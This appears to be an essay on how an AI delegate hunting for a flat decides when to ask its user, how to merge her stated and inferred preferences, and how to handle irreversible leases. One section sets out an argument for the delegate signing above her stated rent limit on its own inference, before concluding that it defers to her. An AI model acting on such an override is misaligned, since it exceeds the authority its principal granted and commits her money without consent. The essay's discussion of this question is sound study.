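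| Rent weight | Utility of A | Utility of B | Bar | Flat she would accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 | B |
| 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.56 | A |

If the delegate doesn't ask her, it should sign for A, which has an expected utility of 0.557. If it asks "A or B?" and her answer is right 90% of the time, the expected utility rises to 0.572. The gain of 0.015 is worth about $25 a month to her, or nearly $300 over a year's lease. If she said in the interview that an interruption at work would have to be worth at least $20, the delegate should ask.

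The landlords may not wait for her reply. If she loses both flats, she has to go back to searching, which is worth about as much to her as her bar, 0.549 on average. That is only 0.023 less than she could expect after answering, so asking is still worthwhile unless the chance of losing both flats is more than about 60%. Losing a flat near her bar would do her little harm, because she is nearly indifferent between taking it and looking further.

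If the flat is outstanding, however, the delegate should sign without asking her. Suppose the revised estimate is 0.75, still with an error of 0.10, and the bar is 0.55. Her answer would raise the expected utility of the decision by less than 0.001, while a 10% chance of losing the flat would lower it by 0.02. If A is the only flat on offer, asking whether to take it gains about $45 over the lease, which justifies a text message but probably not a call during a meeting.

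*Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning*, by Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick, builds this kind of reasoning into an agent's plans. They argue that a long interview beforehand is often impossible or unwelcome. Their example is a tour guide who proposes a hill, sees that the tourist looks tired and offers a café instead. The planner is given a set of possible questions, when each can be asked and a penalty for asking it. It produces a branching plan that includes a question only if the answers would change the later steps enough to outweigh the penalty. Similarly, the flat hunter's delegate needn't ask about ground-floor flats until one comes up. The planner never repeats a question because it assumes that answers are correct and tastes stay the same. The delegate has reason to ask again, since the flat hunter's bar may have moved after three weeks in a hotel.

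During the search, the delegate can also ask her about a real flat, with photographs and a deadline, which removes most of the hypothetical bias from her answer. It should send A and B together without marking its favourite, to avoid steering her.

Her reactions then have to be combined with what she said before. If the interview put her rent weight at 0.60 with an error of 0.05, and her choices since then suggest 0.50 with an error of 0.10, the delegate can weight each figure by one over its error squared:

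(0.60 / 0.05² + 0.50 / 0.10²) / (1 / 0.05² + 1 / 0.10²) = 0.58

Averaging works when the figures differ by no more than their errors would explain. If the interview had given 0.60 with an error of 0.03 and her choices 0.40 with an error of 0.04, the gap would be four times the expected error. An average would probably misdescribe her, since one of the sources is likely measuring something else. Her choices may come from a week when every cheap flat was damp, for example, which she can easily explain if asked. A language model shouldn't settle such conflicts by unaided judgment, since Claude tended to favour the less reliable source in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment.

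### Decisions she can't take back

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly updating a robot's objective can keep the robot on course, provided that it moves slowly enough for the person to react. Marklund and colleagues likewise suggest that an agent should keep learning what its designer wants while it works. These approaches don't suit a lease well, because the delegate makes a year's commitment with one signature, and any correction has to come before it.

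*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) proposes that an agent whose objective may be wrong should avoid actions that reduce its ability to pursue other objectives later. For a flat, this means paying extra for the right to leave early. Suppose there is a 30% chance she will want to leave, staying would cost her $200 a month for the last ten months, and moving again costs $500. A right to leave after two months saves her 0.3 × ($2,000 − $500) = $450 on average, so it is worth up to about $37 a month in extra rent. A delegate that compares only rent and commute would reject that clause.

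Refusals are also irreversible, but another offer usually follows, at least until her lease runs out. That difference justifies some extra margin on long leases early in the search, and little or none in the last week.

### Her stated bar or the inferred one

Flat C comes up at $1,400 with a 40-minute commute. She said in the interview that $1,350 was her limit for that commute. The delegate infers from her past rents and her reactions to other flats that she would really pay $1,450. She is on a plane, and the landlord wants an answer within the hour.

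The argument from autonomy is that her limit marks how far she has permitted someone else to sign in her name, and is not a prediction for the delegate to improve on. She will pay the rent, and she may have planned her budget around the limit. She may also have chosen it because she overspent on her last two flats and resolved not to do so again. A delegate that infers her limit from those flats would undo that resolution. If the delegate may overrule her whenever it is confident enough, only its own judgment constrains it, which is what she set the limit to prevent. Her approval afterwards would prove little, since people come to defend choices they never made.

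The argument from welfare is that she hired a delegate to find her a home, not to enforce a number. She came up with the number in a few seconds, partly as a guess about a market she hadn't seen, and a chance remark about prices might have moved it by $50. If she is still in a hotel three weeks later and learns that the delegate refused C over $50 a month, she will not feel that it respected her. Taking someone seriously includes considering why they gave an instruction, as good human agents routinely do. A delegate that works with a bar of 0.55 is also already interpreting her, because she never said "0.55".

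Both arguments favour asking her whenever that is possible. When it isn't, the stakes for C are about equal: refusing loses her a flat $50 a month better than her limit if the inferred limit is right, and signing commits her to one $50 a month worse than her limit if the stated limit is right. The delegate should therefore defer to her authority and refuse. The welfare argument gets stronger as the gap widens or as her situation changes in ways she hadn't foreseen, such as the hotel closing, but by then the delegate should already have contacted her about a new limit.

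The stated limit can also be higher than the inferred one. Suppose the stated limit is $1,350, the inferred limit is $1,250 and a flat rents for $1,300. She has authorised this lease, so the delegate should sign if it can't reach her, unless her earlier refusals point to a particular reason that also applies to this flat, such as a ground-floor bedroom.

She can settle most of these cases in advance. Before the interview ends, the delegate can ask, "If I can't reach you and a flat is slightly over your limit, may I sign anyway, and how far over can it be?" If she says $50, it has her permission to take C.
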